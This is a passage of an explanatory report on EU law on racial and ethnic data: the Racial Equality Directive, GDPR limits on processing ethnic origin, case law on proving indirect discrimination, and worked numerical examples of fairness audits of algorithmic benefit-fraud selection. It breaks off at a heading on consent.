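# Racial and ethnic data in EU law: the Racial Equality Directive, the limits on collecting such data, and fairness audits of algorithms

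## What the Racial Equality Directive says and what a fairness audit needs

The Racial Equality Directive (Council of the European Union, *Council Directive 2000/43/EC*, 2000) is the European Union's main law against discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. It applies to work, education, social protection, and goods and services, including housing. In its latest five-yearly review, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the European Commission confirmed that the Directive covers discrimination by automated and AI systems in all of those fields.

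Under the Directive, a rule can be unlawful because it puts people of one ethnic origin at a disadvantage, even if the rule never mentions origin and nobody intended the result. Measuring that disadvantage requires knowing which people belong to which group, and many organisations in the EU keep no record of this. The European Commission's page *Equality data* describes some member states as collecting data on inequality and discrimination while others "consciously avoid this approach". *EU legislation and policies to address racial and ethnic discrimination*, by the European Parliament researcher de Groot (2026), attributes the reluctance to collect racial and ethnic data to past abuses of such records. For its 2026 review, the Commission asked governments how they test algorithms for bias, and they reported almost no practical experience of doing so.

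People often explain the missing data by saying that EU equality law bans its collection. The Directive contains no such ban.

### A law addressed to governments

An EU directive sets a result that every member state must reach through its own legislation, whereas an EU regulation applies directly. Article 16 of the Racial Equality Directive gave member states until 19 July 2003 to pass the necessary laws. Under Article 6, they may protect people better than the Directive requires, but may not use it as a reason to reduce existing protection. A person who sues an employer or a benefits office therefore normally relies on a national act, and the wording of these acts and their rules of evidence vary between countries.

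Until 1999 the European treaties dealt with discrimination only on grounds of nationality and sex. The Treaty of Amsterdam, which took effect that year, added Article 13, which empowered the EU to act on other grounds, including racial and ethnic origin. The power was awkward to use because it required unanimity among the governments and gave the European Parliament only a consultative role. Even so, the Racial Equality Directive was adopted in about seven months. According to Eurofound's *Employment and Social Policy Council agrees race discrimination Directive* (2000), the Commission proposed it on 25 November 1999, the Parliament voted for substantial amendments on 18 May 2000, and ministers agreed unanimously on 6 June. It was formally adopted on 29 June. Agence Europe's *Council comes to political agreement on directive banning discrimination* (2000) called this "record-breaking speed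 for social Europe".

Accounts differ on why the Directive was adopted so quickly. Open Society Foundations (2001) described it as a response to the electoral success of Austria's right-wing Freedom Party. Anna Diamantopoulou, then the commissioner for employment and social affairs, presented the agreement as proof of the EU institutions' commitment to fundamental rights. Both may be true, but only the Austrian explanation accounts for the timing. In June 2000, it was still unclear whether a companion proposal on other grounds of discrimination, from the same Commission package, would be adopted.

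The Directive changed the law far more in some countries than in others. According to the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) in *The Racial Equality Directive* (2012), it gave ten countries, including Spain, Poland, Hungary and Romania, their first detailed rules against racial and ethnic discrimination. Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, then a member, already had such rules and needed smaller changes. The agency also interviewed employers' organisations and trade unions. Those in countries with less detailed earlier law tended to question whether the Directive was necessary, because they did not think discrimination was a significant problem. The agency found that national data were often missing, which makes that belief difficult to check.

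### What the Directive covers, and its exclusion of nationality

Article 3 applies the Directive to public bodies and private firms in fields that include recruitment, pay, dismissal, vocational training, education, social security, healthcare, "social advantages", and goods and services available to the public. The Directive has a wider scope than the Employment Equality Directive, also of 2000, which protects people on grounds of religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in connection with work. A system that screens job applicants, prices insurance or selects benefit claimants for investigation can come under the Racial Equality Directive. As the European Commission notes, the Directive does not cover policing or migration control, so a challenge to a police algorithm has to rest on other law.

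Article 3(2) also excludes differences of treatment based on nationality, in the sense of citizenship, and does not affect the rules on the entry and residence of people from outside the EU. If a state reserves a benefit for EU citizens, a Moroccan citizen cannot challenge that condition under the Directive merely because it is based on citizenship. But they can rely on the Directive against a landlord who turns away tenants of North African origin.

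Citizenship and ethnic origin overlap in practice, and the Court of Justice of the EU addressed this in December 2025 in a case about Danish public housing. The Danish legislation used the category "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants", which Denmark's statistics agency defines by a person's citizenship and country of birth and those of their parents. The Court held that neither citizenship nor country of birth is enough on its own to determine a person's ethnic origin, but that a court may weigh either one together with other factors. It also held that a criterion can be based on ethnic origin even when it covers many ethnic groups. A gap between citizens and non-citizens in an audit therefore does not by itself establish a breach of the Directive, but it may be a reason to look for one.

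The Directive also does not define racial or ethnic origin, and it contains no list of groups that an organisation could use to record ethnic origin. Recital 6 rejects theories that separate human races exist, and adds that using the term "racial origin" does not imply acceptance of them. The Court describes ethnic groups in terms of common nationality, religion, language, culture and traditions. National laws also vary. De Groot reports that some omit the word "race", while others cover "presumed" race or name skin colour.

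### Direct and indirect discrimination

Article 2 defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. The comparison may be with how someone else "is, has been or would be treated", so a claimant can point to a hypothetical person if no real one exists. A recruitment program that took ethnic origin as an input and lowered applicants' scores because of it would clearly be direct discrimination. The exceptions are narrow. Article 4 allows different treatment for jobs in which a characteristic related to origin is a genuine and determining requirement, and Article 5 lets states adopt measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantage.

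Indirect discrimination occurs when "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless whoever applies it can justify it objectively. To do so, they must show that it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve that aim. Suppose a firm requires all its warehouse cleaners to write flawless German. This requirement will exclude people from immigrant families more often than others. The firm would have trouble showing that the work requires it, though the same requirement might be justified for an editor.

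The directive's definition of indirect discrimination does not mention intention, so it can cover an algorithm whose developers never considered ethnic origin. American law has a similar concept called "disparate impact". In this report, that term means only the measured difference in outcomes between groups, whether or not the difference is justified.

### No ban on ethnic data

None of the Directive's nineteen articles prohibits asking about, recording or analysing racial or ethnic origin. Article 13 lends support to collecting such data, because it requires each state to have an equality body that assists victims, promotes equal treatment and conducts independent surveys on discrimination.

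Recital 15 leaves the assessment of the facts to national courts and other competent bodies, and adds that national rules may let claimants prove indirect discrimination "by any means including on the basis of statistical evidence". Recitals, which form a law's preamble, help courts interpret the articles but create no obligations of their own. This one also says only "may", so it does not require states to admit statistics. Still, a ban on collecting the data would fit badly with a preamble that lists statistics as a means of proof. Under Article 8, once a claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the respondent must prove there was none.

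The European Network Against Racism (ENAR), a campaign group that wants more data collected, considers the supposed ban a misconception. Its *Equality data* maintains that neither EU law nor the law of any member state prohibits collection, provided that people give the information voluntarily and the collector respects data protection rules. The claim about national law is sweeping and needs qualifications, particularly for France. On EU law, ENAR has support from a study published by the European Commission (2017), which has less of a stake in the question. The study has a section on member states whose laws oblige or promote the collection of data on race and ethnic origin, and such laws would be hard to reconcile with a ban in the Directive. In its 2026 review, the Commission also said that victims must have easy access to evidence, including statistics, and promised to work on a recommendation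 on equality data, meaning any data that describe or help to analyse inequality between groups.

The Directive does not require employers or public offices to collect ethnic data. The restrictions on collecting it come from data protection law, above all Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and from national law, which is strictest in France. Statistical practice also restricts collection. In Germany, for example, official statistics do not record ethnicity.

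### A fairness audit in numbers

A fairness audit tests whether a system's decisions or errors affect some groups more than others. In an invented case, a public office pays benefits to 10,000 people and uses a computer system to choose whom to investigate for error or fraud. The system flags 1,000 of them. For the sake of the example, the office knows each claimant's ethnic origin, and 2,000 of them belong to an ethnic minority.

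| Group | Claimants | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 2,000 | 360 | 18% |
| Others | 8,000 | 640 | 8% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

The simplest measure is the difference between the two rates, which is 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points. Another common measure is their ratio, 18 ÷ 8 = 2.25, which means a minority claimant is 2.25 times as likely to face an investigation. Both are worth reporting. If the system flagged 1.8% and 0.8%, the ratio would still be 2.25, but the difference would be one point and far fewer people would be affected. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The system does not flag 82% of minority claimants and 92% of the others, and the ratio of those figures is 0.89, which makes the disparity look much smaller although the decisions are the same.

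How precisely an audit can measure the gap also depends on the number of claimants. If we treat the 10,000 claimants as a sample of everyone the system will ever judge, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 8 to 12 points. An office with 250 claimants could see the same percentages, with 9 flagged out of 50 and 16 out of 200, but the interval would then be roughly −1 to 21 points, so chance could account for the whole gap.

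Without the column that records origin, the office can see that the system flags 10% of claimants, but not how the rate differs between groups. That 10% is a weighted average, 0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 8%, and many other pairs of rates produce the same total. The system could be flagging 10% of each group, half of the minority claimants and nobody else, or 12.5% of the others and no minority claimants. Even if the office learned from a survey that a fifth of its claimants belong to the minority, it would have only one equation for two unknown rates.

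A gap of 10 points does not by itself amount to indirect discrimination. The Directive sets no numerical threshold for a "particular disadvantage", and the office may try to justify its system. Recovering money paid in error is a legitimate aim. Whether the system is an appropriate and necessary means depends partly on how often it picks the right people. To measure that, an auditor also needs a column with the true outcome of each case.

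Suppose that 4% of claimants in each group have received money they were not entitled to, and that the system flags three quarters of them in both groups. It then correctly flags 60 of 80 such people in the minority and 240 of 320 among the others. The remaining flags, 300 in the minority and 400 among the others, are wrongful. The system therefore wrongly flags 15.6% of the 1,920 minority claimants whose cases are in order, and 5.2% of the 7,680 such claimants among the others. This rate, which statisticians call the false positive rate, is three times as high for the minority, compared with 2.25 times for flags overall. With different true outcomes, the same 360 and 640 flags could give a much smaller gap in wrongful flags, but this could not be detected from the table above.

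These outcomes are hard to obtain even for an office that records ethnic origin. The office investigates the people it flags, so it can work out that 83% of flagged minority claimants had claims in order, against 62.5% of other flagged claimants. But it has no outcomes for the 9,000 people it never investigated. To estimate the false positive rate, it would have to investigate a random sample of them too. Past investigations are a poor substitute if officials examined one group more closely, because they will have found more of that group's errors.

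### Why deleting the column does not close the gap

Keeping ethnic origin out of the system's inputs stops the system from using origin openly, as it did in the plain case of direct discrimination above. It does little about proxies, which are inputs that correlate with origin. The European Commission gives postcodes as an example. Suppose the benefits office's system has never held any data on origin and looks only at where people live. It flags 25% of claimants in certain districts and 5% everywhere else.

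| Where claimants live | Minority claimants | Flagged | Other claimants | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed districts (25% flagged) | 1,300 | 325 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Elsewhere (5% flagged) | 700 | 35 | 6,800 | 340 |
| Total | 2,000 | 360 | 8,000 | 640 |

The totals are again 18% and 8%. The system treats both groups identically within each area, and the whole gap arises because 65% of minority claimants live in the listed districts, against 15% of the others. A system that learns from old case files will pick out these districts without a handmade list if past investigators found more errors there. It can also combine the postcode with household size, type of job or dozens of other details that each carry a little information about origin.

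In law, a neutral-looking criterion of this kind is primarily a matter of indirect discrimination, although the Commission concedes that the line between direct and indirect discrimination can be difficult to draw with algorithms. The office has to decide separately which data the system may use and which data an auditor may use. It can withhold ethnic origin from the system and still keep or obtain it for checking the results. If the office has no such data, the system will go on flagging 18% of one group and 8% of the other, and the office will see only the overall rate of 10% in its records.

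## How indirect discrimination is proved, with and without statistics

In the example, a benefits claimant under investigation knows only that the office picked her. She cannot see the list of districts, and she does not know who else received a letter or where their families came from. If courts required the full table before hearing her, she could never bring a case. The Racial Equality Directive therefore divides the burden of proof between claimant and respondent, and courts have let claimants meet their part without statistics.

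### The steps of a claim

The claimant starts by identifying the "provision, criterion or practice" she objects to. If she knows about the districts, she can challenge that criterion; otherwise, she can challenge the office's whole selection method.

She also needs a comparison group, and which group is used can decide the case. A comparison confined to the listed districts would show no disadvantage, because it leaves out the effect of choosing those districts. Testing that effect requires a comparison across all the office's claimants.

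Comparison is harder when two grounds combine. Suppose the system flags women of North African origin far more than anyone else, but shows no clear gap for women or people of North African origin in general. In *Parris*, a 2016 case about a pension scheme, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a rule cannot discriminate on a combination of grounds if it does not discriminate on either ground separately. According to the European Commission, 14 member states have laws that recognise discrimination on multiple grounds, and five states reported difficulty finding a suitable comparison group for such cases.

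The claimant must then show that the practice puts people of her origin at a particular disadvantage. She need not show that it harms all of them or spares everyone else. In the example, most of the people flagged do not belong to the minority.

At this point the burden of proof can shift to the respondent. Under Article 8, if the claimant establishes "facts from which it may be presumed" that direct or indirect discrimination has occurred, the respondent must prove that it has not. The claimant must still prove those facts in the ordinary way, but she need not prove that discrimination is the only explanation for them. The shift matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the respondent then loses if the court remains unsure, whereas normally the claimant would.

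Member states may adopt rules that favour claimants further. The shift in the burden of proof does not apply in criminal proceedings, and states need not apply it where the court itself investigates the facts, as German administrative courts do. The second exception could matter when people challenge decisions by public offices, since they often do so in administrative courts.

The respondent can dispute the disadvantage or justify the practice. In the earlier example, 300 of the 1,000 people whom the benefits office flags have received money they were not entitled to, compared with about 40 in a random selection of 1,000 claimants. This supports the office's argument that its system is an appropriate way to find errors, but does not show that the system is necessary. If the office could remove the districts from the system and still find 290 of the 300 cases, while the gap between the groups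 fell from ten points to three, it would struggle to explain why it needed the districts.

### Why the Directive refers to a "particular disadvantage"

Earlier tests for indirect discrimination compared proportions. Under a 1997 EU directive on the burden of proof in sex discrimination cases, the test was whether a neutral measure disadvantaged "a substantially higher proportion of the members of one sex". Under Britain's Race Relations Act 1976, it was whether the proportion of a racial group able to comply with a condition was "considerably smaller" than that of other people. Such tests are workable for sex because nearly every payroll and population register records it, but few EU countries had comparable records of ethnic origin.

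The Racial Equality Directive instead drew on case law on migrant workers. In *O'Flynn*, decided in 1996, an Irish worker in Britain had applied for help with the cost of burying his son in Ireland, but the British scheme paid only for funerals held in the United Kingdom. The Court held that it was enough that this condition was liable to affect migrant workers more than British workers and risked placing migrant workers at a particular disadvantage. He did not need to prove that it affected a substantially higher proportion of migrant workers in practice. The Directive's definition is also conditional, covering a practice that "would put" people of one origin at a particular disadvantage.

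British Home Office minister Mike O'Brien told Parliament in 2000, when explaining the new wording, that other member states could not or would not collect racial statistics. Brightmine's *EU Race Discrimination Directive*, a legal commentary for employers, reports that he associated the new test with cases in which statistical evidence was unavailable and expected only a "small" number of people to benefit. The commentary called this reading questionable because it relied on recital 15 and not on the text of the Directive. The criticism is sound, since Article 2 applies the same definition of indirect discrimination whether or not statistics exist.

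### Proof without statistics

The clearest evidence is an admission. In *Feryn* (case C-54/07), a director of a Belgian firm that installed garage doors said publicly that it would not hire "immigrants" as fitters, because customers did not want them in their homes. The Belgian equality body sued, although no rejected applicant had come forward. In 2008 the Court of Justice held that such a statement was itself direct discrimination in recruitment, since it would deter people from applying. The statement also created a presumption that the firm's recruitment policy was discriminatory, which the firm could rebut by showing that its actual hiring did not match the director's words. Article 8, the rule on the burden of proof, applies to indirect discrimination as well. A design document that told developers to look for people of a certain origin could presumably be used as evidence in the same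 way.

Most claimants have no such admission and must try to get information from the respondent. *Meister*, case C-415/10, shows that EU law gives them little help. Galina Meister, born in Russia, held a Russian engineering degree that Germany recognised as equivalent to a German one. She applied twice to a German company advertising for an experienced software developer, and it rejected her both times without an interview. She suspected discrimination on grounds of sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked the company to disclose the file of whoever had got the job.

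The Court held in 2012 that a rejected applicant has no right under EU equality law to learn whether the employer hired someone else, or why. But it held that a national court may count an employer's refusal to disclose any information as one fact supporting a presumption of discrimination. In Meister's case, the national court could weigh the refusal together with the company's failure to interview her and the fact that it did not dispute her qualifications. An organisation that keeps its algorithm entirely secret therefore takes a legal risk, though the judgment does not specify how much it would have to disclose to avoid that risk.

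In a later sex discrimination case, *Schuch-Ghannam* (2019), the Court held that a claimant need not produce specific statistics on the affected workers if they are difficult or impossible for her to obtain. National courts could look at general labour market data instead. The same reasoning would help a claimant under the Racial Equality Directive, but only if general data on ethnic origin exist. Otherwise, she has to use other evidence.

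The Court accepted such evidence in *CHEZ*, case C-83/14. CHEZ, a Bulgarian electricity company, normally installed meters about 1.7 metres above the ground. In Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, it put them on pylons at a height of six or seven metres, where customers could not read them. The company said it was preventing tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district but was not Roma, complained. The Court held in 2015 that she could rely on the Directive because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. The European Commission notes that a few member states may still require a close relationship between the claimant and the protected group.

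CHEZ had treated everyone in the district alike, so the Court compared them with the company's customers throughout the urban area. It left the final assessment to the Bulgarian court but listed facts that could support a presumption of direct discrimination. The company had used the high meters only in districts known to have mainly Roma inhabitants. It had also suggested that Roma did most of the tampering, offering no evidence and saying only that this was common knowledge. If the practice was only indirectly discriminatory, preventing fraud and protecting safety could still be legitimate aims. The Bulgarian court would then have to decide whether CHEZ could achieve them by less restrictive means, and whether the practice did excessive harm. The practice applied to every household in the district, whether or not anyone there had tampered with a meter, and the Court described it as offensive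 and stigmatising.

Nobody needed a record of each customer's ethnic origin, because the ethnic composition of the district was well known. This kind of proof works less well when the groups are more mixed. In the invented benefits case, 52% of claimants in the listed districts belong to the minority, compared with 9% elsewhere. A court could not infer those shares from the reputation of the districts, so somebody would have to count the claimants in each group.

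### The school figures in *D.H.*

*D.H. and Others v Czech Republic* is the leading European case in which statistics established the disadvantage. The European Court of Human Rights decided it in 2007 under the European Convention on Human Rights, not the Directive. The court belongs to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. The applicants were 18 Roma from Ostrava whom the authorities had placed in special schools for children with learning difficulties in the late 1990s.

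The applicants relied on figures from questionnaires sent to the city's head teachers. Roma made up 56% of pupils in the special schools (762 of 1,360), compared with 2.26% in ordinary primary schools (about 754 of 33,372).

| Pupils | In special schools | In ordinary primary schools | Share in special schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roma | 762 | 754 | 50.3% |
| Others | 598 | 32,618 | 1.8% |

A Roma child was more than 27 times as likely as another child to attend a special school. The Czech government objected that no official data on pupils' ethnic origin existed, and that the head teachers had merely given their opinion of who was Roma. The Court conceded that the figures might not be entirely reliable, but accepted them because they showed a dominant trend that both the government and independent monitoring bodies had confirmed.

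The burden of proof then passed to the government, which argued that the placements followed psychological tests and had the parents' consent. The Court was not persuaded that the tests took account of the children's background, or that the parents had understood what they were agreeing to. It found a violation by 13 votes to 4. A smaller panel of the Court had rejected the claim the year before.

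The Court's acceptance of imperfect data may be the most useful part of the judgment for an auditor. The Court asked whether the statistics appeared "reliable and significant" on critical examination, and did not insist on official figures or on the pupils' own description of their origin. The size of the gap surely made the data easier to accept, because the disparity would have remained enormous even if the head teachers had misclassified a fair number of pupils. The same degree of error could erase a gap of two or three percentage points. The Court also said that claimants could prove indirect discrimination without statistics.

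### How large the gap must be

No European court has set a minimum disparity for proving indirect discrimination. *Seymour-Smith*, a British sex discrimination case that the Court of Justice decided in 1999, shows how uncertain the required size was under the older test. British employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in their job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The Court thought that, on the face of it, the percentage of women was not considerably smaller. But it added that a smaller disparity could be enough if it stayed fairly constant over a long period. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found the disparity large enough, but the claimants still lost because the government had justified the rule.

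The women's rate was 0.89 times the men's, the same as the ratio for claimants who escape investigation in the benefits example. But the ratios for the people at a disadvantage are quite different. Women were 1.38 times as likely as men to fall short of the two years, while the ratio for claimants who face an investigation is 2.25. A court could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same facts depending on which ratio it used, and no European judgment settles which one it should use.

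*CHEZ* lowered the threshold, at least in principle. The Court held that it is enough for a practice to particularly disadvantage people of a given ethnic origin, and that the disadvantage need not be serious, obvious or especially significant. In sex equality cases, however, the Court has continued to ask about proportions, even though the law there now uses the newer wording. In *Villar Láiz* (2019), about the pensions of part-time workers in Spain, it said that a particular disadvantage could be proved, for example, by evidence that a rule disadvantaged a significantly greater proportion of one sex. It did not say how much greater the proportion had to be.

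The European Court of Human Rights has not treated statistics consistently either. In *Oršuš v Croatia* (2010), a case about separate classes for Roma pupils, it found the statistics too weak to establish a presumption of discrimination by themselves. It still found discrimination, partly because the schools had placed only Roma children in separate classes on the ground that their Croatian was poor.

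Sample size also matters. In *Enderby*, a 1993 case on equal pay, the Court of Justice told national courts to consider whether statistics covered enough people and whether they reflected chance or short-term effects. The office with 10,000 claimants would probably meet that test, but the one with 250 might not. The Court has not set a significance level.

American enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. EU law has no equivalent threshold, so an auditor who reports that a system "passes" at 80% has not shown that it complies with the Directive. After *CHEZ*, a gap of 18% against 8% among 10,000 people looks strong enough to raise a presumption of discrimination, but this is a judgement about how courts would reason, not a settled rule.

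### Algorithms as evidence

The first difficulty with an algorithm is finding out which inputs it uses. The Dutch guide *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026) classifies an algorithm as directly discriminatory if one of its variables, categories or selection tools explicitly refers to a protected group. Someone with the list of inputs could check for this without statistics. In 2018, for example, Finland's equality tribunal ruled against a credit company whose scoring system openly used sex, age, place of residence and native language. The scores showed that an applicant who spoke Finnish would have received the loan if he had been a Swedish speaker.

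Outsiders seldom have this access. *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) describes French campaigners' attempt to examine a system that the family benefits agency used to score claimants' risk of fraud or error. After they made a freedom of information request, the agency released the source code of former models but not the current one, and redacted the lists of variables. Even a complete list would not have shown how the variables affected different ethnic groups.

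Robin Pocornie, a Dutch student, shifted the burden of proof without seeing the code of the exam software she challenged. During the pandemic, the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam monitored online exams with software that had to detect the student's face. Pocornie, who is Black, reported that it repeatedly failed to find her face and that she had to shine a lamp on herself. She complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, whose decisions are not binding. In December 2022 the Institute found that her experience, together with research showing that face detection often works less well on darker skin, was enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination. General assurances about the software did not rebut that presumption, and the Institute gave the university time to produce better evidence.

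The university succeeded in October 2023, when the Institute examined data from Pocornie's exam sessions and concluded that the university had shown that her skin colour had not caused the difficulties. The Institute did criticise how the university had handled her complaint. Article 8 helped Pocornie because its presumption forced the university to produce technical records that she could not easily have obtained or interpreted herself. But this help was limited, because the university and its supplier controlled those records, and one student's exam logs are not enough to establish how often the software fails for dark-skinned students in general.

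The Overijssel district court reached the opposite conclusion on 29 October 2024, in the case of one student who had appealed against a decision by DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students who live away from their parents receive a higher grant, and DUO checked whether they lived at the address they had given. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter from the education minister to parliament, describes how the agency chose whom to check. A computer system assigned risk points based on a student's age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. Staff then reviewed the resulting list and decided whom to visit at home. If the inspectors concluded that the student did not live there, DUO could reclaim the money and impose a fine.

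None of the three criteria refers to ethnic origin, but the system classed students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, and staff manually selected them for home visits six times as often. These figures come from a study that used data on origin that the first investigators did not have, supplied by the national statistics office. The study found no sign that individual officials had discriminated deliberately. The ministry suggested that the officials' instructions may have contributed to the disparity, for example by excluding student residences from visits.

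The selection also lacked a justification. DUO had checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, and an evaluation of these checks showed that age and level of education did not predict misuse well enough. Distance had some predictive value, but only for certain distances and only among students in higher education. The Ministerie van OCW concluded that DUO had neither based its selection on validated research nor evaluated and corrected it properly. Checking a random sample that includes people a system would not have selected can therefore determine whether an organisation has a defence, as well as measure error rates.

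The court held that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully because the selection was indirectly discriminatory. It excluded that evidence and, because there was no other, annulled the decision against the student. The government then announced that it would cancel all fines and repayment demands resulting from the same selection process between 2012 and June 2023. It expected this to affect about 10,000 students and cost more than €47 million, before administrative costs. The minister acknowledged that some students who had deliberately abused the grant would also get their money back.

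The ruling does little to clarify how large a disparity must be to prove indirect discrimination. The previous education minister had already accepted in March 2024 that the process was indirectly discriminatory, so the student did not face an agency determined to deny it. The main lesson, on remedies, is that a biased selection can invalidate a decision even if the person selected has broken the rules.

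### What member states reported in 2026

The European Commission's report COM(2026) 364 of 13 July 2026 found that, among member states, only the Netherlands mentioned cases of algorithmic discrimination that a court or equality body had dealt with. The report cites the Overijssel ruling and the Dutch equality body's investigation into childcare benefits, but not the exam software case. The Finnish decision predates the period under review, 2021 to 2025. The finding is therefore best read as a summary of what governments reported, not as a complete count of cases. It still suggests that very few people have tested the law in this way.

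Fourteen member states and three quarters of the equality bodies surveyed reported significant obstacles to applying the rule that shifts the burden of proof in discrimination cases generally. They mainly blamed a lack of awareness or understanding among courts and lawyers. Only two states had acted on the problem. The German equality body has proposed reducing the amount of evidence claimants need and giving them a right to information from the respondent, which they lack under *Meister*.

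Governments and equality bodies also reported trouble obtaining the initial evidence. Sixteen states allow claimants to use situation testing, in which otherwise similar testers differ in one characteristic, such as ethnic origin. Only Austria reported rules that make algorithmic discrimination easier for victims to prove or reduce the technical burden on them.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, should give equality bodies another way to get evidence. Under Article 77, designated bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation on high-risk AI systems, including those used in recruitment and to decide on public benefits. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether discrimination has occurred, these bodies can ask market surveillance authorities to organise technical testing of the system. By the time of the Commission's report, 21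 member states had designated some or all of their equality bodies for this purpose.

An amendment postponed the main rules for these systems until 2 December 2027. When the Commission consulted equality bodies in mid-2025, only Finland's felt able to assess an AI system for discrimination. The others lacked experience, specialised staff and technical resources, so a right to request a test may not help claimants much until equality bodies have staff who know what to ask for.

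## Racial and ethnic origin as specially protected data

A court or an equality body can weigh figures like those in the benefits example only if somebody has recorded or estimated each claimant's origin. The GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data, prohibits this unless one of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2) applies. The ban, in Article 9(1), covers the processing of personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin", along with data on religion, political opinions, health, sexual orientation and a few other matters. Processing means almost anything done with data, from collecting and storing to combining and deleting.

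Sex and age are not among these special categories, so an employer can compare how its hiring software treats men and women without needing an exception. It can make the same comparison by ethnic origin only if an exception applies or if its method uses no personal data about origin.

### From Convention 108 to the GDPR

The prohibition grew out of concern about discrimination. In a 1973 resolution on private data banks, the Council of Europe advised against recording "information which might lead to unfair discrimination". Its Convention 108 of 1981 was Europe's first binding treaty on personal data. Article 6 allowed automatic processing of data revealing racial origin only if national law provided appropriate safeguards.

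The EU's Directive 95/46 of 1995 was stricter. Its Article 8 required member states to prohibit the processing of data revealing racial or ethnic origin, with listed exceptions (Ringelheim 2009, *Collecting Racial or Ethnic Data for Antidiscrimination Policies*). The GDPR kept this structure when it replaced the directive in May 2018. Under the directive, a state could add exceptions for reasons of substantial public interest either by legislation or by a decision of its data protection authority. The GDPR requires a basis in EU or national law, so the authority's decision is no longer enough by itself.

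Ringelheim traces European unease about such records mainly to the Holocaust, when persecutors used population registers to find Jews and Roma. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, a 2023 paper on testing automated systems, mentions the view that Article 9 protects people preventively, because an organisation that never learns a person's origin cannot use it against them. This works against an official who would discriminate deliberately, but it does not prevent discrimination through proxies such as the listed districts.

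### When data "reveal" origin

Article 9 can apply even if nobody has explicitly recorded a person's ethnicity. In three judgments between 2022 and 2024, none of them about ethnic origin, the Court of Justice extended its prohibition to information that can be deduced from other data.

Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The head of a publicly funded organisation refused to file a declaration of interests, parts of which an ethics commission would have published online. The Court held in 2022 that publishing the name of a person's partner could indirectly disclose that person's sexual orientation, and that Article 9 therefore applied. It rejected a narrower reading based on the article's reference to data "concerning" sexual orientation, which might suggest a closer link than "revealing" does. The same conclusion is easier to reach for ethnic origin, because the article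 covers data "revealing" it.

In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court considered how Meta linked Facebook users' accounts to their visits to other websites and apps. It held that if those visits revealed sensitive information, the special protection applied whether or not the information was correct or the company had wanted it. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), the Court treated orders for non-prescription medicines that a pharmacy sold through Amazon as health data, even though it was only probable that customers were buying for themselves.

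The benefits office might use software to estimate from claimants' surnames how likely each person is to have North African ancestry. On the Court's reasoning, each estimate would be data revealing ethnic origin, even though it is only a probability and may be wrong. The Dutch legal scholars van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht*, also conclude that an organisation may not get around the prohibition by inferring applicants' ethnicity from other data. An auditor therefore needs an exception to the prohibition whether they infer people's ethnicity or ask for it.

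The Court has yet to rule on whether an ordinary list of names counts as special category data. If it were always enough that someone could infer ethnicity from a name, firms would need an Article 9 exception to run their payroll. The British data protection regulator avoids this result by looking at purpose, and its guidance treats a surname as special category data when somebody uses it as a sign of ethnicity. An organisation in the EU cannot safely rely on that test, because the Court held in *Meta Platforms* that the company's aim is irrelevant.

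Country of birth raises a similar difficulty. In the Danish housing case, the Court held that country of birth alone does not determine a person's ethnic origin. But the Court was interpreting the Racial Equality Directive, and under Article 9 a probable link to ethnic origin may be enough to make data sensitive. A column recording parents' birthplaces could therefore be sensitive data even if it were too weak to prove someone's ethnic origin in a discrimination claim. A cautious auditor would treat it as sensitive, at least when using it as a proxy for ethnic origin.

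### Anonymous and pseudonymised data

The GDPR applies only to information about an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, one considers all the means anybody is reasonably likely to use to identify them. A table showing that the system flags 18% of minority claimants and 8% of the others identifies nobody, so the office can publish it freely. The GDPR does apply to the file behind the table, which has a row for each claimant, until nobody can trace the rows to individuals.

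Replacing names with codes, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation, usually does not take data outside the regulation. The data remain personal for anyone who can match the codes to the names. Their status for other people was disputed until September 2025, when the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. An outside auditor who receives a coded file may therefore fall outside the GDPR, but the office that prepared it is still covered and needs an exception to record or add the claimants' origin.

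Ringelheim applied the same distinction to the usual ways of collecting equality data. Situation testing and anonymous workplace questionnaires generally involve no personal data, while censuses, administrative registers and questionnaires that record names do. Sample surveys sometimes do, because researchers often need a list of people to contact even if they publish only totals. Anonymity also depends on the size of the groups. If the office with 250 claimants broke its results down by district, age and origin, some groups might contain only one person, whom neighbours could recognise.

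In a fairness audit, the auditor cannot match anonymous questionnaire answers to the system's decisions afterwards, so the questionnaire has to ask people about both their origin and the decision they received. This works if they know the decision, as a claimant under investigation does. A rejected job applicant may not know whether the software or a recruiter turned her down.

### Consent

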